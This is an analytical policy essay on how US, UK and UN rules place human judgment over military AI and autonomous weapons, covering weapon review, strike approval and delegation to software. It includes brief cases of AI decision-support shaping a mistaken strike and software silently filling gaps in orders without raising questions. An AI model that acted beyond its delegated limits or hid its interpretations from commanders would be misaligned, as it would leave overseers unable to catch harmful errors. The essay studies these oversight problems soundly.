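Phalanx fits the second exemption when it defends its own ship against missiles. The circling munition that dives on enemy radars fits none of the exemptions, because it attacks equipment without a supervisor and isn't defending anything. A sentry gun that selected people as targets would need review even with a supervisor watching. A weapon that officials had already approved would need another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings had since changed substantially.

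The senior officials review only the weapons that the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit to them. If one of these bodies concludes that its weapon is exempt, the department's acquisition rules are supposed to make it document why. A department-wide working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when someone asks. A weapon that its developers wrongly classify as semi-autonomous may therefore never reach the senior officials.

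The directive applies only to weapon systems, so decision-support software seems to be outside it unless the software forms part of a weapon. Senior review, the directive's most demanding procedure, therefore doesn't cover the kind of AI that the US military has used most visibly in the Iran war. It would not have covered the warehouse strike in the earlier example, because an officer selected the target and the software that recommended it was not a weapon. The old images in that example are realistic. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

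### Who signs, and what they have to verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Two officials take part in both approvals.

| Official | Political appointee | Role in the review | Question the office is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Yes | Approves at both stages | Does the weapon fit US policy? |
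| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | Approves before development | Can engineers make it work safely? |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Yes | Approves before fielding | Is it ready to buy and support? |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | No | Approves at both stages | Can the forces use it as intended? |
| Deputy Secretary | Yes | May waive the review | Is the need urgent enough to skip it? |

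Four of the five officials are political appointees, and appointees give two of the three approvals at each stage. The President chooses all five with the Senate's consent, but the Vice Chairman is a serving general or admiral whose term isn't tied to elections.

The last column describes each office's general role. In the review itself, all three officials at each stage must verify every item on a list. Before development, they mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment when they use the weapon as the department expects, accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and limits the likelihood and consequences of failure. They also need a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.

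Before the military fields a system, the appointees need a demonstration that its controls, training and doctrine let people exercise judgment and obey the law of war. They also need tests showing that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department must have completed a legal review and set up monitoring for changes in the system's surroundings, its input data and the way people use it. If the warehouse software had been part of a weapon under review, somebody monitoring its data might have noticed that the images were three weeks old.

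The reviewers do well on power, one of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, because the weapon needs approval from all three and any one of them can stop it. Whether they meet the knowledge condition is less certain. An under secretary will not run tests, so in practice "verify" must mean reading others' findings and asking good questions about them. The working group helps because it includes representatives of the department's lawyers, its AI office and its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who evaluates whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

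The division of labour between the under secretaries is odd, though. The head of research and engineering, who must have a technical background, approves weapons only before development, when there are few test results. By the time there are more, the acquisition under secretary has taken over. Title 10 requires that official to have extensive experience in system development, engineering, production or management, so an experienced manager with no engineering background could qualify. The research office still has a representative in the working group, but its head can no longer veto a weapon.

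There is still a good argument for having appointees decide. The directive's definition of failure explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk. Engineers can estimate how often a weapon will hit the wrong thing, but deciding how often is acceptable is outside their expertise. That is a judgment about whose lives to risk and for what purpose, and in a democracy it seems right for someone answerable to elected leaders to make it. The judgment can be sound only if the estimate is sound and the official understands how uncertain it is.

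### The waiver and how often anyone has used it

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. The waiver removes the senior approvals and the lists of things to verify, but the human-judgment standard, the testing requirements and the services' own legal reviews still apply because they are in other parts of the directive. A weapon under a waiver should therefore still have gone through testing and legal review, but no senior official would have to confirm that it had.

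The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the urgency has passed. One appointee, the Deputy Secretary, can therefore override the need for three officials' judgment, probably with little attention to spare. The Deputy Secretary needs to know what a full review would probably catch, but the directive does not require anyone to provide that information.

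It is hard to tell how often officials have used either procedure. In 2019 officials said that no weapon had yet required the review, but the department has since made autonomous weapons a priority, so their statement is weak evidence of current practice. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer describes the procedure but gives no count of reviews, approvals or waivers. According to the primer, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

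Members of Congress should know more than the public. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the secretary to send the defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029. The fiscal 2026 act also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver. In June 2026 Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota proposed, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, that the annual report also include an assessment of how the department reviews these weapons. The amendment's stated purpose was to improve oversight of "human command responsibility".

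These reports give the secretary a definite but modest task. To report accurately on approvals, the secretary's office has to find out what the under secretaries approved. But it can do that after the fact, so reporting doesn't involve the secretary in the decision.

### Trump's order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11. In it, he ordered the defence secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Deputy secretaries had issued the 2012 and 2023 versions, but Trump assigned this update to the secretary by title.

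Trump did not specify what should happen to the human-judgment standard or the senior review. He wrote that the update should account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. One part of that policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a secretary could decide that a second senior review is such a barrier. Another part requires AI systems to be controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is close to the definition of human oversight, and a secretary could cite it to keep or even strengthen the review.

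The memorandum also makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. These obligations don't require the secretary to know how a weapon selects its targets.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update might speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

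1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from the recommendations of decision-support systems?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates a system to cause such an incident?
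4. What protects civilians in the countries that host US forces?
5. Has the department briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how regularly does it do so?
6. Which staff are responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and does the department's autonomous warfare group have its own?

Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not received a reply, though the deadline was still some days off. His second and third questions raise the risk that an enemy might *want* the weapon to make a terrible mistake, which most discussion of human judgment leaves out. He did not ask who would approve weapons under the new directive, or what those people would have to know.

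In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the directive's definitions need only an update. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. If it had changed the directive without announcing it, the fiscal 2024 defence act would still have required the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why.

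The department has also been reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. His planning team is to prototype a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The team's leaders report directly to him, and on 30 November they set a target for the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes their view that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

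Hegseth wants the new command to have powers like those of a military service. Under the 2023 directive, the services and Special Operations Command must submit their weapons for senior review. An updated directive would presumably have to give the new command the same obligation, because otherwise it would be unclear who submits the weapons the command develops.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

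Congress could take some of these choices away from the secretary by writing the rules into law. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 4 June (Roll Call, 2026), and the Senate committee approved its own on 10 June by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Field (2026) reads both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

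The Senate committee's version goes much further on autonomous weapons. As Liang describes it, human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to meet set criteria for testing and keep a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository could help a secretary more than anything in the 2023 directive, because they would let someone far from the weapon learn what it had done.

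The committee's draft also bans using AI to start a nuclear launch, and bans lethal attacks by AI or autonomous technology unless people exercise appropriate judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase also used in Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). So the Senate text, like the directive, is about the judgment of people close to the weapon.

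Most of the Senate language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill makes the secretary legally responsible for ensuring that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and consistently monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons. It is also meant to define the levels of judgment, but its levels describe how dangerous a weapon is. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. The bill does not explain how much thinking a person has to do at either level.

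Coons and Reed would also change who reviews the weapons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a weapon before prototyping or development without consulting anyone else, and again before fielding in consultation with the Vice Chairman. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would no longer take part. This would put the decision to field in the hands of the appointee who must have a technical background, so the person deciding would know more about the technology, but it would remove two officials who can now refuse approval. Each verification would last three years, whereas approvals under the directive have no expiry date.

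The bill would also let the secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from its oversight and review requirements. The secretary would first have to find, after a review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than the verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then have to notify the defence committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply.

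This would be real power over an outcome, and the question is almost entirely technical. To answer it well, a secretary would need to know how the tests compared the two kinds of weapon and whether the test conditions resembled the battlefield. The committees provide a second check, but it may not be secure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision, and a veto by a single committee looks open to the same objection.

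Liang writes that the House committee's text instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the issues in the Senate text, with less detail and more deference. One House provision seems better targeted than the Senate text. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes it as requiring guidelines on AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, which would cover the warehouse software. Coons and Reed also extend their review beyond weapons to other AI capabilities, but one of their exceptions is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to partly undo that extension.

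In July three House members from both parties proposed something closer to what the unnamed defence official had described as existing policy. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The bill would exempt missile defence, and for the first five years it would also require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. Because of the word "or", a department could claim to satisfy the rule with oversight alone and name almost anyone as the overseer. The five-year rule is harder to evade, because somebody has to check the target by other means.

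Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that establishes the human's central place in decisions about force. It is uncertain whether Congress will do so this year. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, and its *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that Congress had not settled the overall level of defence spending in early December. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Republicans as hurrying to advance their priorities before the handover. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the new one will have to start again.

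## Strike approval and delegated authority

Senior review determines which autonomous weapons the US armed forces may field. The forces choose what to attack, with those weapons or any others, through a separate process called targeting, in which the defence secretary acts mostly at the beginning. The fullest public account of targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that commanders follow when they choose and approve targets. The Joint Staff has revised the doctrine since, most recently in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public.

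### From a political aim to an attack

Targeting has six phases, which often overlap. Suppose a President wants to stop a hostile state from firing rockets at its neighbour. In phase 1, the President and the secretary give strategic guidance to a joint force commander, the officer in charge of the operation. The commander turns it into military objectives, such as cutting the enemy's supply of rockets, and issues targeting guidance. The targeting guidance covers priorities, how forces must identify a target, what they may do to it, and which subordinates may approve targets in the commander's place.

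In phase 2, analysts treat the enemy as a set of connected systems and look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most. The warehouse from the earlier example would enter the process here, when analysts open an electronic folder on it with images and other evidence that it holds ammunition.

Two checks can follow. In *vetting*, intelligence agencies examine whether the target does what the command thinks it does. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily have misread, or that may have civilian uses too, because the agencies couldn't vet every target. The commander can attack despite the agencies' doubts. In *validation*, a board checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on a target list, while schools,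 hospitals and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

A mistake in the folder can get past both checks. If every image shows lorries and crates, the commander may see no reason to ask for vetting, and the board will correctly find that striking an ammunition store serves the objectives.

In phase 3, planners choose a weapon, and trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage it would cause. The estimate depends on the weapon, the point of impact, the nearby buildings and assumptions about who is inside them. A smaller bomb or an attack at night can lower it. In phase 4, the commander approves, changes or rejects a prioritised list of targets, and subordinate commanders assign forces to it. In phase 5, units plan and carry out the attacks, after confirming that each target matches its description on the list. In phase 6, staff assess the results and may recommend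 another attack. Throughout, a military lawyer reviews the choice of targets and advises on the rules, but the commander makes the decision.

The full sequence suits a fixed target such as a warehouse. A rocket launcher may be in the open for only ten minutes, so forces use *dynamic targeting*, which shortens the sequence to finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target before an attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all of these steps on its own.

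The Joint Chiefs give an example from Afghanistan. On 16 September 2003, intelligence sources detected a target outside a remote village. Analysts used US Central Command's criteria to assess the danger to the surrounding area. The crew of an AC-130 gunship then identified the target and received clearance to fire. The US assessed that they killed eight enemy fighters. The Joint Chiefs don't mention anyone calling Washington, and higher headquarters influenced the attack through criteria it had written beforehand.

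### What reaches the secretary

| Phase | What officers and their staffs do | What the defence secretary normally does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Set military objectives and targeting guidance | Gives strategic guidance with the President and approves rules of engagement |
| 2. Target development | Find, vet, validate and list targets | Nothing |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Choose weapons and estimate civilian harm | Decides on sensitive targets that commanders refer, unless the President does |
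| 4. Commander's decision | Approve the list and assign forces | Nothing |
| 5. Execution | Order and carry out attacks | Nothing |
| 6. Assessment | Measure the results | May change the guidance in light of them |

The secretary's broadest tool is the rules of engagement. The secretary can use them to declare a force hostile, put an area off limits or reserve a kind of attack for a higher headquarters. The secretary can also use them to keep engagement authority with a few generals out of caution, or to let those generals delegate it for speed.

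Secretaries also shape targeting through general policy. In 2022 Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that built on work under three predecessors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. A later secretary can undo such a policy. According to an annual report by the Department of War (2026), civilian-harm work at the combatant commands had shrunk or stopped by the end of fiscal 2025, although some commands kept part of their staff.

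The secretary reviews individual attacks mainly when they involve "sensitive targets", where an attack could kill many civilians, cause a diplomatic crisis, poison land or water, or turn public opinion. Commanders refer these targets to the secretary or the President for review.

This safeguard has two weaknesses. The first is that combatant commanders normally write the criteria for what counts as sensitive, so they help decide which of their own strikes get reviewed. The secretary can insist on different criteria, but must know enough to ask for them. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the safeguard depends on someone recognising the danger to civilians. If staff have labelled a school as a military building, they may estimate few civilian deaths, and the decision will stay at a lower level. That may be relevant to the mistaken strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed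 an estimated 120 children. A secretary who personally reviewed every strike with a high estimate of civilian deaths could still have missed it.

### What an order has to carry

Most attacks therefore depend on delegation. A delegated order works if attacks that its author never hears about still go the way the author would have wanted. This is the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied to a chain of command, and it requires the order to contain a good deal:

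- its purpose, so that subordinates can tell when following the letter of it no longer serves that purpose
- the kinds of target it covers, and the evidence required before anyone treats something as one of them
- how much risk to civilians and to friendly forces the author accepts
- where it applies and when it expires
- who may approve an attack, and which cases must come back to the author.

The Joint Chiefs want commanders to explain acceptable risk clearly enough for officers on the scene to act on it when they have no time to call. They also warn that limits suited to a major war may be wrong for a small operation, so an order that was clear in one campaign can mislead officers in the next.

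Delegating to a machine is easiest when the order leaves little to interpret. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines an uncrewed aircraft that a commander has authorised to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. Its software has passed its tests, and it fires when it identifies a bomber. Horowitz holds the commander responsible and sees no loss of human judgment, just as he sees none when a pilot fires a missile that finds its own target and can't be recalled. He thinks autonomy is generally easier to accept where the battlefield is "cleaner", and that an autonomous tank would be much harder to justify because it would meet a greater variety of situations.

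That seems right, and it also shows the argument's limit. An order to shoot down enemy bombers in a war zone needs few exceptions, because hardly anything that looks like one should be spared. An order to destroy ammunition stores in a city needs dozens of exceptions, and human subordinates supply the ones nobody wrote down. An officer who sees washing on the warehouse roof may realise that the author of the order did not have this in mind, and she can hold off and ask.

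When software fills the gaps in an order instead, several things can be lost, including the questions people would send back up the chain of command. A classifier that has never learned what washing on a roof means won't flag it, so the person who wrote the order doesn't discover that it was incomplete.

Meaningful oversight also requires knowing who made the choice. Suppose a secretary requires "reasonable certainty" before a strike. An engineer has to turn that standard into a number, and sets the software to recommend buildings that score above 90 out of 100. Months later, users complain that it finds too little, so the engineer lowers the threshold to 80 and more buildings appear on the list. Someone with no engagement authority has changed the rules for using force, and nobody had to tell the secretary.

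The third is the possibility of refusal. Officers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders and know they may have to answer for obeying one. Developers can train software to decline some requests, as the dispute over Claude showed, but they can also remove that training, and the software can't be court-martialled for carrying out an unlawful order.

People also stray from orders, especially when they are tired, frightened or angry, while software can apply a specific rule, such as a ban on strikes near hospitals, the same way every time. Systems built on language models can also take in a commander's purpose in ordinary words and may interpret it sensibly, but the commander may never see the interpretation he is relying on. Delegating to software looks safest when the order is specific and someone tests whether the software treats unusual cases as the person who gave the order would.

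### Johnson's Vietnam targets

An official who distrusts delegation can approve targets personally. President Lyndon Johnson came close to doing this in Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. He and a few advisers reviewed proposed targets, often at lunch on Tuesdays. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took part, but no serving officer attended regularly until late 1967. They weighed the military value of each target against the risk to aircrews, the likely civilian deaths, and the danger that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war.

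In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the Joint Chiefs had recommended attacks on 359 targets and that the administration had authorised 302 of them, about 84 per cent. Some of the 57 it had not authorised were in populated areas, in ports or near the Chinese border.

McNamara probably came closer than any other modern defence secretary to choosing what to bomb, day after day. By the conditions from Sterz and colleagues, he and Johnson clearly had power over the outcome, but their knowledge was uneven. They were better placed than a pilot to judge how China might react, but badly placed to know whether clouds covered a bridge that morning or whether the enemy had already moved its fuel. Officers complained that approvals from Washington couldn't keep up with the weather or the enemy's movements.

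Although President Johnson was famous for picking targets, he left that choice to pilots on most sorties in the Rolling Thunder air campaign. These sorties were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots flew along a route and attacked the trucks, trains and boats they found. Johnson controlled them indirectly, by setting restricted zones around Hanoi and Haiphong and along the Chinese border.

### Rumsfeld's threshold

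In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reviewed only the strikes that planners expected to be the deadliest for civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that air commanders needed Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on high-value targets at the Pentagon, later gave a similar account, but said that the requirement began at 30 expected deaths and that cases could go to Rumsfeld or to President George W. Bush. The evidence that Rumsfeld refused none of the strikes comes from press reporting, and the department does not appear to have published a list of the referrals with their casualty estimates and outcomes.

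An approval rate of 100 per cent doesn't by itself show that the secretary is a rubber stamp. Suppose planners start with 200 strikes above the limit that requires the secretary's approval. They bring 120 below it with smaller bombs or different timing, abandon 30, and refer 50. The secretary approves all 50, but the limit has changed or stopped three-quarters of the strikes. If planners instead start with 50 strikes and refer them all unchanged, and the secretary approves them all, the approval rate is still 100 per cent but the limit has had no effect.

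The record needed to tell these cases apart includes what planners changed before they referred a strike, what the secretary asked, how long he took, and what he sent back for more work. Without it, the 2003 figures don't show whether Rumsfeld scrutinised the strikes or was careless. Anyone who cites his approvals as proof of human control needs evidence of that scrutiny. If every estimate was above 30, the strikes he approved were expected to kill more than 1,500 civilians in total. It would be surprising if an independent reviewer had found no reason to refuse any of them.

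Johnson was willing to refuse strikes in Vietnam, but the refusal figures don't prove that he caught mistakes. He often refused for political reasons that the Joint Chiefs understood but disagreed with.

A deeper problem in 2003 was the quality of the information behind the estimates. Planners already used software for them, a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" that modelled the pattern of a blast. If the program underestimated the harm from a strike, the decision might not reach Rumsfeld at all. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) also found that US forces had located Iraqi leaders partly by intercepting their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres, a circle of roughly three hectares that could hold dozens of houses. All 50 of the acknowledged strikes on leaders failed to kill their intended targets. It isn't clear how many of these were among the strikes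 that went to Rumsfeld, a group of similar size. For any that did, the useful question would have been how anyone knew that the target was in the building. A defence secretary can ask that without an engineering degree, but he needs to suspect that the evidence might be weak.

In 2018, the Pentagon dropped from its doctrine the number of expected civilian deaths that had served as a limit in strike decisions (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the 2018 doctrine that staff must not use a numerical process alone to decide whether to approve a strike or refer it upwards. They had good reason, because 29 expected deaths for a minor target may be far worse than 31 for a vital one. But it is much easier for an inspector or a secretary to check afterwards whether a strike complied with a fixed limit than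 to audit a claim that staff used their judgment.

### Nuclear launch

US law doesn't require the secretary's consent for a nuclear launch, which the President alone can order. Advisers, including the secretary, may join a conference call if there is time, but the President doesn't have to consult them or follow their advice. The President proves his identity with a code, and a military command centre sends the order to the crews of the missiles, submarines or bombers. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but the secretary has no legal veto over a lawful one.

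James Schlesinger later said that, as defence secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in August 1974, he told military commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. This would have given him something like a veto, but nobody tested the instruction. It had no clear legal basis, and if it had worked, an appointee would have been overruling the elected president from whom his own authority came.

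Nuclear policy is also the one area where the US government has formally promised a human in the loop. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, applied the promise to all actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" matters for AI because software that interprets satellite warnings could mislead a President even if he makes the final choice himself. A secretary's real influence here comes long before a crisis, through the war plans the department prepares and the warning systems it buys.

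### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff's April 2026 revision of the targeting doctrine has a new chapter on the future. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces Bloomberg's June report. The chapter describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

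This is a forecast and does not by itself permit anything. An autonomous weapon would still have to meet Directive 3000.09, including senior review where required. The phrase "initiates actions" is broad enough to cover both software that turns a camera towards a suspicious lorry and software that launches a missile at it. Bloomberg's quotations don't make clear which the Joint Staff meant. Still, officers train from doctrine and learn from chapters like this what to prepare for.

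The revision also cautions against over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight", and an appendix states that automation is no substitute for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible, whatever tool they use, for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The revision calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a multi-year process and also put more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Air Force's own targeting doctrine, reissued on 1 May, also adds requirements on civilian harm. By then, the department had cut much of the staff who worked on reducing it.

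A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This may be true of present AI, depending on what counts as AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older autonomous air defences, such as Patriot, follow fixed if-then rules. It considers modern systems different in kind because engineers train them and can't reliably predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

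The most important change in delegation may come well before any fully autonomous weapon. Every combatant command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and in March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to give it stable long-term funding. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a further step, in which software agents propose targets almost at once. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" and "controlling" the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. That distinction is hard to apply in practice. If software finds the target, picks the weapon and estimates the harm, the commander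 controls the final approval, but the software has shaped everything he knows about the earlier steps.

Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Armed forces that want the speed AI offers will also be under pressure to move approval to lower levels of command. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends changing how authority is delegated so that European forces can attack quickly and on a large scale, while keeping strong legal safeguards.

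A secretary who agrees to let AI initiate actions will see even fewer attacks than today, so more will depend on the orders written beforehand. Those orders need to specify which actions the AI may start and on what evidence, which actions must wait for a person, and who may change the software's settings and whom they must tell. The secretary has the authority to demand all of this, but Bloomberg's account of the new doctrine mentions no such requirement. Until someone imposes one, engineers and vendors will make some of these choices by default.

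## What the United Kingdom and the UN talks require

Under the US standard, commanders and operators exercise judgment, while political appointees approve the weapons. British policy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons divide these responsibilities differently. They vary in how much responsibility falls to the operator, the commander, the official and the state, and in whether a minister has any role.

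### Human involvement in British policy

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It covers most of the ministry's AI, from personnel software to weapons, and expressly includes decision-support tools. It would therefore cover the software that recommended the warehouse strike, although the US directive did not.

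The ministry's policy requires meaningful human control, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the US standard, how much involvement a system needs depends on what it does and where.

The phrase is vague on its own, but the ministry adds some requirements. Human involvement must continue "throughout the AI-lifecycle", from design to use, and must give people control over both the system's operation and its effects. For every agreed use, the ministry's staff must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and they must re-examine both if the use changes. An army that had approved the warehouse software for open desert would have to do this before using it in a town.

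British policy requires humans at several levels. The ministry writes that a system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator", and it wants a named person to be responsible for each contribution to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. This is a sensible remedy when everyone in the chain relies on somebody else. The rules are also demanding, and the ministry concedes that they are in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

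### Which risks reach a British minister

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), and all had nominated one by the time the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The RAISO makes sure that every AI project in the organisation has proper checks. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the RAISO taking over responsibility for it must understand and accept the risk. The heads of these organisations must ensure that anyone they delegate such authority to has suitable qualifications and experience. A RAISO therefore comes closer than a minister to the person Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were looking for, who knows the system's limits and answers for its use.

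Staff give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. An organisation can usually approve a minor or moderate risk itself, while a major one goes to a department-wide committee. A critical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, "or Ministers by exception". So even critical risks normally go to a career official who stays when the government changes, whereas the US senior review relies mostly on political appointees.

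The ratings have a flaw similar to that of Rumsfeld's threshold. Staff rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard were "in place and working as intended". Suppose the warehouse software could kill hundreds of people by mistake, but an officer has to approve each target. That safeguard might lower the rating from critical to moderate, and the case would stay with the army. If the officer has one minute per target and approves nearly everything, the rating is too low, but no minister would have a reason to review the case. The ministry gives special attention to AI used in weapons, but referral to the top still depends on the level of risk. A minister who wanted to catch such cases would also have to ask for ratings that assume no safeguards.

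The ministry expects its leaders to keep evidence of their risk decisions, partly to give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". By convention a British defence secretary sits in Parliament, almost always in the elected House of Commons, and faces questions from other members every few weeks while the House is sitting. The US Constitution bars federal officeholders from sitting in Congress, so a US defence secretary has no constituents, though congressional committees can summon the secretary to testify.

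The British minister is easier to question, but the Prime Minister makes the appointment without a confirmation hearing or vote, so Parliament has less say than the US Senate over who gets the job. Sitting in the Commons doesn't teach the minister about AI either. If a member asks whether a targeting system is safe, the minister will mostly repeat what officials have reported, so the reliability of the answer will depend on how well they tested the system.

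### The text that negotiators drafted in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

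In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central demand was for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The measures by which states should ensure it included:

- operating the weapon under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations
- making sure that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate and control the weapons' effects, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
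- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

A defence secretary belongs to the chain of command, but most of these measures fall to people planning a particular operation. In a United Nations transcript of a later session, a speaker explains that the people who control the systems "may not necessarily be the same personnel" as those in the broader chain of command. Under the draft, the state should also test the weapons, train the people who use them and investigate incidents. A minister would contribute mostly to these state duties.

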